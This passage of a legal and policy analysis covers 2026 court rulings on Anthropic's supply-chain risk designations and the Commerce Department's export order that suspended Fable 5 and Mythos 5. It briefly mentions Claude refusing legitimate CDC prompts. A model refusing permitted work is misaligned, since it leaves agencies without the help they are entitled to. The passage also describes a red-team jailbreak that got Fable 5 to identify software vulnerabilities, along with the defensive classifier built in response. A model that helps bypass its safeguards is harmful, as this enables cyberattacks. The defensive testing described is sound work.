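Anthropic's third successful claim rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts review federal agencies. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was the easiest part to decide because the government conceded that he had no power to impose it. The government argued only that his post announcing the ban was not a final decision that a court could review. Judge Lin held that it was final because the head of the Department had announced it publicly, in unqualified terms and with immediate effect.

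She then considered whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk at all. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts, such as hiding code, and its reference to "an adversary" as a real limit on the law's scope. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or openly insisting on a contract term. If it did, the secretary could exclude any supplier he found difficult, and the ordinary protections for contractors would mean little. She said she would reach the same result even with maximum deference to the Department, because it had given no concrete reason to expect sabotage.

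Judge Lin also held that the Department had broken the required procedure because it did not seriously consider milder measures, sent Congress incomplete notices, and had the wrong official assess the risk. The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision anyway. She replied that fuller information might have changed his mind, and that nobody could know what Congress would have done if he had briefed it properly.

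Finally, Judge Lin found that the Department's stated reason was probably not its real one. An official may favour an outcome before the analysis begins, as the responsible secretary did in *Biden v. Texas* (2022), where the Supreme Court accepted the decision. But his department had spent six weeks reconsidering that decision, whereas the Defense Department completed Anthropic's designation within two business days of Hegseth's post. Judge Lin also allowed Anthropic to introduce Michael's email of 4 March, in which he said the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She said she would have found pretext even without it.

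### The other agencies, the President and the remedy

Anthropic's fourth successful claim was against agencies that had obeyed the President's post. A provision of the same act, 5 U.S.C. § 558, forbids agencies to impose sanctions that no law authorises. The agencies called their actions "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional software. That would normally be a fair description of dropping a product, but many of these agencies had said they were acting on the President's instruction. Judge Lin ruled against the Defense Department and eight others: Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

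Five more, including Commerce and NASA, had taken only interim steps and won on this claim. Four bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, had taken no action against Anthropic and won on every claim.

The claim Anthropic lost was its broadest, that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave the President power to order every agency to stop using a company's products. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic had cited the purchasing statutes only in passing, and that under Supreme Court precedent a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the authority. She therefore left open whether a President could give the same order for a reason other than punishing speech.

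The government asked the judge to return the designation to the Department for correction and leave it in force in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*. She refused because the errors in *Hesai* were only procedural, while Hegseth had gone beyond what section 3252 permits. She held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation and Hegseth's directive cancelled. She also held that it was entitled to a permanent injunction, since cancelling them would not stop agencies from carrying out the President's post. The injunction binds the agencies, not the President, who was not a defendant. She also refused the government's request to delay the injunction for seven days.

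The government had argued that Anthropic did not need such protection because it was still speaking freely and its valuation had risen. Judge Lin attributed both to her injunction, which had blocked the measures for five months.

The next day, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Department in the case, agreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that national security does not end judicial review. But he objected that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a critical AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which she left the Department free to do, but it does not show that Anthropic would sabotage a system, which is what section 3252 requires.

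The government's appeal against the March injunction was still on hold when she gave her judgment. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published a detailed account of both cases on 13 November, and it mentions no appeal against that judgment.

### The D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the second designation

Two days after petitioning the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic asked the court to suspend the section 4713 designation until the case was decided. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, their ruling was four pages long, compared with the 43 pages Judge Lin had written two weeks earlier.

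The judges weighed the harm to Anthropic, which they described as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against the danger of having judges manage how the Department obtains vital AI technology during a war. They did, however, put the case on a fast schedule. They also described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation, in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Five months later, the majority similarly concluded that the contract dispute, not the company's speech, had caused the designation.

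In its May brief, the government told the court that Hegseth had acted well within the discretion the statute gives him (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*). At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess him at all (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Henderson called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). She had been on the panel that refused to suspend the designation in April, but that refusal did not settle whether the designation was lawful.

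The court asked both sides for further written arguments after the hearing. According to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the judges on 4 June that it had received the government's decision on its request for reconsideration. A second petition filed that month, No. 26-1162, apparently challenged that decision. The court joined it to the first, No. 26-1049, and ruled on both together.

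### The decision of 25 September

Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) sets out his reasoning in detail, though the firm plainly disagrees with it.

The first issue was whether Anthropic could manipulate Claude. By then the government had also dropped its claim in this court that the company could interfere with an installed model. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. It treated Claude's past refusals of government requests as evidence of risk, even though Anthropic had resolved them. Judge Lin had considered one such episode from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected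 some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody at the agency had suggested malice. The majority also gave weight to the concerns Anthropic had expressed about the Department's "AI-first" strategy.

Anthropic then argued that section 4713 requires bad intent. The law's definition of the risk lists sabotage, the malicious addition of unwanted functions and the extraction of data, and ends with "or otherwise manipulate". The company read that phrase in light of the acts listed before it, and argued that Hegseth therefore had to find a risk of malicious manipulation and had not done so. The majority held that no finding of malice was necessary.

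The wording gives each side some support. "Otherwise" suggests that the last item resembles the earlier ones, and sabotage is hostile. But Congress attached "maliciously" only to introducing unwanted functions, and a supplier can extract data for ordinary commercial reasons. The problem with the majority's reading is its breadth, since almost every company that writes or updates software could manipulate that software. If that ability is enough, the remaining safeguards are the findings that the risk is significant and that exclusion is necessary, and the court largely deferred to Hegseth on those. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills would also qualify.

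The majority spent little time on Anthropic's argument that the Department had milder options. It also accepted that Hegseth could act before hearing from the company, saying that national security required speed and noting that the Iran war began within days of the dispute. Anthropic replied that the Department had kept using Claude and working with the company after the designation, but the judges thought this work was too limited to matter. They added that Anthropic had since been able to respond and that its response had not changed Hegseth's findings.

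The majority agreed with Anthropic, as the court in California had, that the company had engaged in protected speech and suffered a serious penalty. But the judges found "no causal connection" between the two. In their view, Hegseth acted because the contract negotiations failed, and he would have had the same reason to act if Anthropic had said nothing in public.

Judge Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, almost certainly arguing that Anthropic did not meet it. The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but that would have been a reason to join the majority, and her remarks at the hearing also suggest that the summary omits a "not".

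### Why one designation fell and the other stood

The two rulings are compatible on the statutory questions. Judge Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was likely to act as "an adversary", a word that does not appear in section 4713's definition. The majority relied on this difference in wording to distinguish her decision.

The procedures under the two laws also differ, so a mistake under one was not necessarily a mistake under the other. Section 4713 has a route for urgent cases that section 3252 lacks, and the rule about who must write the risk assessment comes from the Department's regulations under section 3252.

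The judges were also reviewing different actions. Judge Lin assessed the designation together with the President's post and a ban on private business that the government could not defend. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the section 4713 designation, a much more ordinary use of government power. It also had the Department's later decision on reconsideration, so Anthropic's complaint that nobody had listened to it was weaker there.

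The two courts applied similar standards of review. Both could overturn a decision that was arbitrary, unconstitutional or outside the agency's authority, but they differed in how much they trusted the Department. Judge Lin looked for evidence that sabotage was likely, and accepted sworn evidence and an email from outside the official file. The D.C. Circuit majority was willing to defer to Hegseth's prediction of a risk that nobody could rule out. A court that asks only whether a risk is possible will nearly always find for the government, because no supplier can prove that it will never tamper with its product.

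### Where the two rulings conflict

The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations and with almost identical findings, so it is difficult to see how Anthropic's speech could have been a substantial motive for one and unconnected to the other.

The sequence of events gives the majority's account some support. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February and tied it to the contract terms. Amodei published his refusal two days later, so that statement cannot have prompted the threat. But Amodei had already published an essay in January and given an interview to The New York Times in February, and the press had reported the dispute before the meeting. Michael also named hostile publicity as a factor that raised the risk. This evidence would fit a finding that speech was one motive among several better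 than a finding that it played no part. Even then, Anthropic would win only if the government failed to prove that the refusal alone would have led to the same decision.

The courts also disagree about whether there was an emergency, though both accepted that a real one can justify acting before a hearing. Judge Lin found that the Department had shown no need for haste, while the D.C. Circuit cited the war. The war made reliable software more important, but it does not explain why the Department could not wait 30 days for a reply from a company whose product it planned to keep using for six months. The stronger argument for speed is that the Department may have wanted to stop new purchases and subcontracts at once. The majority's ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which the same court had decided five weeks earlier. The day after *Hesai* was issued, Anthropic sent the panel a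 newly issued decision, presumably *Hesai*.

Neither decision overrides the other. Judge Lin must follow the Ninth Circuit and the Supreme Court, and the D.C. Circuit does not have to follow her. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with her reasoning, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the dispute.

### The outside briefs and the request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision in an en banc rehearing. It raised all of its arguments again. The government filed its opposition on 18 November.

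Courts seldom grant such requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the chances are better than usual because the issues are new, one judge dissented and a California court took a different view. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't show how often the court left such rulings alone. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when he published his article.

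Anthropic had attracted unusually broad support from outsiders before the panel ruled. The docket lists fifteen briefs filed for it on 22 April, from groups that rarely appear on the same side:

- Former secretaries of the armed services, former senior national security officials and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, all filed for Anthropic.
- So did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, and four technology trade associations.
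- The American Civil Liberties Union filed with the Center for Democracy & Technology. Catholic theologians and a group of investors submitted briefs of their own.
- In a brief that Gibson Dunn (2026) prepared in March and revised in April, 149 former judges argued that courts have no "national security" exception to ordinary review.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute filed joint briefs supporting Anthropic in both the California court (Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, 2026) and the Washington court.

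The docket shows a single brief on the government's side, from Thayer. The imbalance doesn't indicate which side the law favors, as the panel's decision proved, but it shows that contractors and former officials saw a threat beyond Anthropic. The trade associations had told Judge Lin that their members feared the same treatment, without any findings or process.

### What is barred now

As matters stood on 20 November 2026, the section 4713 designation was the only one of the four measures still in force.

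| Measure | Legal status | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The President's order to all agencies | Judge Lin's ruling forbids the agencies she ruled against to carry it out | Civilian agencies can buy Claude, or choose another supplier for lawful reasons |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Struck down | Defence contractors can buy from Anthropic and sell to it in their other business |
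| Section 3252 designation | Struck down | The Department cannot use it to exclude Claude from national security systems |
| Section 4713 designation | Upheld; rehearing request pending | The Department can exclude Anthropic from the technology purchases the law covers, including as a subcontractor |

Anthropic's victory in California does little to help it regain business with the Defense Department itself. The surviving designation evidently covers Claude Gov, the version built for national security users, because the D.C. Circuit's reasoning concerned that product. Even without any designation, the Department could decline to buy Claude, and neither court suggested otherwise.

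Contractors face the most immediate uncertainty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that a contractor whose contract contains the standard clauses implementing FASCSA may have to find out where it uses Anthropic's products in government work and report that use. The contractor may also have to stop using them to perform the contract if the Department directs it to. The firm says the facts of each case will determine whether this extends to administrative tools, such as an assistant used in the contractor's accounts office. The designation does not cover a contractor's work for private customers.

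## Export licences and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The designations of March 2026 limited what the Defense Department and its contractors could buy from Anthropic. Export-control law can also restrict what a company provides to its private customers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used this law to require a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

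### How a licence requirement normally arises

Companies can export most American products without a licence. The exceptions are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items and specifies which destinations need a licence for each. It normally adds a category by publishing a rule that describes the item, so exporters can check whether their product fits and, if it does, apply for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review the applications.

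BIS had written such a rule for AI models once before, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the list under the number 4E091. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted both models whose weights were already public and closed models less powerful than the best public ones. BIS believed no existing model met the rule's criteria, and it took public comments for four months.

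The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and did not enforce it. But BIS did not formally remove 4E091, the control on model weights, until November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control was still formally in effect when Commerce acted against Anthropic, but Commerce did not rely on it. It would have been of little use, because customers use Fable 5 without receiving its weights.

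### Is-informed letters and deemed exports

BIS can skip the public stages by sending one company a private is-informed letter stating that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes how Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction, and broader public restrictions often followed.

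Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the bureau consults other departments on licence applications but not necessarily on these letters. S&P Global (2026) reported that he confirmed there had been no interagency review of the Anthropic letter and said none was required.

Under the deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b), a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. For example, a chip company that shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer in its Texas office is treated as having sent them to China. An employer can follow this rule because it knows its employees' nationalities, but an AI company with hundreds of millions of users usually does not know its users' nationalities.

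### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which was addressed to Amodei and required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement expressly covered deemed exports, so it applied inside Anthropic's own offices.

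The requirement took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's ordinary online system, but until it received one it risked prosecution for serving any foreign user. The requirement would last until BIS changed it in another letter.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)** is the part of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported.
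- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)** lets BIS impose a licence requirement by informing a company that there is an unacceptable risk of an item's use by military intelligence in certain countries, or of its diversion to them. The countries include China, Russia and Venezuela.

Lutnick named a type of risk but did not explain what had caused it or how a foreign intelligence service might use the models.

### Who counted as a foreign person

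Anthropic wrote that the order covered any "foreign national", and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it as reaching "non-citizen" employees. On either description, an immigrant with a green card would have lost access. But Lutnick used the term "foreign person", and § 772.1 of the regulations excludes both citizens and lawful permanent residents from that term. It covers people on temporary visas, such as the H-1B visas many engineers hold, and companies incorporated abroad.

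Permanent residents could still be affected when they travelled, because the letter also covered every foreign destination. If using a model counts as exporting it, letting a green-card holder or an American citizen use Fable 5 in Paris was an export to France, though either could lawfully have used it in the United States.

### Why everyone lost access

To keep serving its American customers, Anthropic would have had to know where each user was and whether that user was a foreign person. The company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Selling only to American companies would not have solved the problem, since they also employ foreign persons. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers within hours and kept its older models running.

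Lutnick had left Anthropic few alternatives to a full shutdown, though he had not demanded one. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have kept some customers whose staff it could check. An exemption for whole organisations, like the one Lutnick granted two weeks later, would have made this easier still by removing the need to check individual employees.

The order was also a poor match for the danger. An American criminal who got around Fable 5's safeguards could do as much damage as a foreign one, yet the letter still allowed Americans in the United States to use the model. The shutdown removed that risk too, but only because Anthropic could not comply more narrowly.

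### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic said the order came after the government learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, although Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. Kessler would not confirm to the House committee that Jassy had done so, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

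The government had a serious reason to worry about a jailbreak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave only a small group of trusted organisations access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to the public, and its safeguards were the main barrier to ordinary users getting the same abilities.

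David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's side in public. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

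Anthropic replied that the finding was a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a specific behaviour. The company said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It tested other models on the same vulnerabilities and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5.

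Anthropic added that the US government had helped test the safeguards before release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, which would mean that officials changed their minds within three days.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence that either side offered, though the company ran the tests itself. It suggests that this jailbreak gave attackers very little. It does not address the broader worry that if researchers could find a narrow jailbreak so quickly, someone else might find a worse one. Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. But the same is true of its competitors' models, and Anthropic warned that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

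### The 18 days

Anthropic's technical staff spoke to officials almost every day and met them at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sent Lutnick an open letter asking him to lift the restrictions. The letter later had more than 120 signatories, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Many people in cybersecurity use such models to find flaws before attackers do, so the shutdown took a tool away from defenders too.

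On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the evidence behind the military-intelligence finding and whether other models had the same abilities. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem and what it now had to do to get the requirement lifted. They requested a reply by 26 June.

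On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the licence requirement in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that "certain trusted partners" could now use Mythos 5. Under the main terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The annex named more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

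Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, therefore returned first. This was reasonable if the government was mainly worried about who could use it, since officials could approve each organisation on a list but not each member of the public. The original restrictions still applied to Fable 5, and to Mythos 5 for partners abroad. Semafor reported that European officials and other US allies were frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions.

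Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. It restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give its other partners access, but said it was still coordinating with the government on this.

| Date of letter | What Lutnick decided | The reason he gave | What he could still do |
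| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June | Both models need a licence for every foreign destination and every foreign person | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Keep the requirement until BIS issued another letter |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 needs no licence for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own | Progress in the talks and adequate safeguards for trusted partners | Change the list or the scope of the requirement |
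| 30 June | Neither model needs a licence | Updated evaluation of the diversion risk, and Anthropic's commitments | Reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change |

Other details come only from the press. Semafor wrote that officials were worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautions that the suspected Chinese connection rests on anonymous sources. Some outlets suggested that Lutnick relented because of industry criticism and fear that foreign competitors would gain ground, which is plausible, but he gave neither as a reason.

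### What Anthropic promised

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on releasing current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if the company failed to meet these commitments. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to meet them, whether or not a court could enforce them.

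Anthropic published a more detailed list the same day:

- It will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
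- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, so some of this was not new. The government's early access matters most to the business, because testing could delay the revenue from a new model.

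Anthropic also trained a new classifier for Fable 5, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the product customers got back is slightly less useful. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the shutdown looks weaker.

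Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. An agreed scale would have let both sides argue more precisely in June, though the government would have good reason not to let developers write it alone.

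### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Fable 5 runs on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud suppliers, and customers send it requests and receive its answers over the internet. Export law fits this arrangement much less well than it fits sending the model's weights abroad or giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. The requirement therefore had its strongest legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. But Rozenshtein pointed out that applying it to them could be counterproductive, because it might exclude the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

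Commerce's position on ordinary customers was much weaker. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it, and Fable 5 users do not receive even the object code.

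BIS had also told companies for years that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the BIS website when the firm wrote. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

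Commerce could respond that people can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The object-code rule weakens this argument, because BIS does not treat a program as released just because someone could laboriously reconstruct it. Distillation also takes many questions, so it is a better reason to control large-scale use than to stop a single person from asking one.

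The government could better argue that the models' answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Rozenshtein suggests that this could include a model's output. If Fable 5 gave someone abroad working instructions for a controlled cyber weapon, that person would have received information. But this argument would make only some answers exports. Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers might help to build. To justify a ban on every use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

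Anthropic might also have relied on § 734.7, which exempts software that is already widely available to the public. If giving people access to Fable 5 releases the model, as Commerce assumed, Anthropic had released it to the public on 9 June. A court might well reject this argument, since no customer had a copy to pass on. But Commerce would find it awkward to argue that access counts as a release elsewhere in the regulations but not under § 734.7.

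### Whether the military-intelligence rule covers every country

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited group of countries. Canada is not one of them, so the rule does not appear to let BIS stop civilians there from using Fable 5.

The government's best answer is that the rule also covers diversion, where an item sold to a harmless buyer ends up with a dangerous one. An online account is much easier to pass on than a machine. A Chinese intelligence officer could use an account opened by a front company in Singapore, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check who was using it. A requirement limited to the listed countries might therefore have achieved very little.

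This argument justifies going beyond the listed countries, but not necessarily to every foreign person. Almost any product can be diverted, so if that possibility were enough to justify a worldwide requirement, the list of countries would serve no purpose. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the intelligence concern a factual basis, but says a worldwide requirement on these grounds has no precedent. The risk was particularly hard to see for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company knew and could supervise. Lutnick exempted them from the requirement for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

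### Whether section 4817 allows an order to one company

Commerce's other ground, § 4817, does allow it to act against a single company. Under the statute, Commerce can impose an interim control by, for example, informing a person that a licence is required. Congress therefore expected Commerce to use private letters before writing a general rule.

The power applies only to technologies that the government has already identified as emerging or foundational, through a process that involves other agencies and public notice. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kessler testified that is-informed letters do not need interagency review. His testimony describes how BIS normally issues the letters, but it does not show that Commerce had met this separate condition.

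Commerce needed to win on only one of its two grounds. But both apply only to exports and transfers, so neither would help if a court decided that using a hosted model is not an export.

The government's choice of Anthropic also raised suspicions of retaliation. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. But retaliation would have been harder to prove than in March. The Amazon report gave officials a reason unrelated to Anthropic's opinions, and within two weeks OpenAI had also limited a release at the government's request.

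### What review was open

Anthropic could apply for licences, persuade Commerce to withdraw the licence requirement, or sue. It chose to negotiate, probably because a lawsuit would have been slower and riskier. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions Commerce makes under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, one of the laws that later helped Anthropic overturn the section 3252 designation. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but not simply that they reasoned badly. Even Anthropic's successful request for an injunction in March had taken 17 days, almost as long as the June shutdown.

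One of Anthropic's customers, an American legal-software company called Legion LegalTech that has employees in Canada, sued the US government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that the model was "integral" to its platform, and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which American sanctions law protects from some government restrictions. Lutnick lifted the requirement a week later, which gave Legion the main thing it wanted from the court.

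The government could still make a reasonable case for acting as it did. The public was already using an exceptionally capable model whose safeguards officials believed were flawed, and writing a general rule would have taken months. Commerce used a power that Congress had provided for new technologies, and withdrew the licence requirement within three weeks. Amodei had himself argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models.

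But Amodei had tied that power to third-party assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions, and Lutnick's letter included neither. The government's strongest argument is the need for speed, and its weakest is that export law covers the use of a hosted model at all. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could specify the technical abilities that concern it in a temporary category on its control list. That would be almost as quick as a private letter, and every developer could read it.

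BIS has since claimed wider power over remote access, though to chips rather than models. In November 2026 it issued a rule restricting the supply of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this departs from BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity is not an export. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule also lets BIS impose licence requirements by notifying individual companies.

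The same rule abolished 4E091, the only control written specifically for AI models. Developers therefore have no published threshold to check their next release against. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the President's June executive order.

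## Pressure without a binding order

Kessler's remark about the tools at BIS's disposal was a nonbinding warning. Much of what the government did to AI developers in 2026 was also nonbinding. Officials threatened, asked, investigated and negotiated. A developer that refused would usually have broken no law, but it had to consider which binding power the government might use next.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

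On 24 February Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), published the next day, explains what the Act might allow.

The main power to compel companies, 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a), lets the President put defence orders ahead of a company's other orders. Agencies use it regularly, including for software. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity, the Army's requests could go ahead of a bank's. But Hegseth already had access to Claude and objected to the terms, which priority would not have changed.

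The same provision also lets the President require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. These powers come closer to what Hegseth wanted, but courts have hardly tested them. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The main recent use was during the pandemic, when the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies.

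The government had applied the Act to AI once before, when President Biden used a separate part of it, Title VII, to make developers report on their training and safety tests. Republicans called this overreach, even though it required only disclosure.

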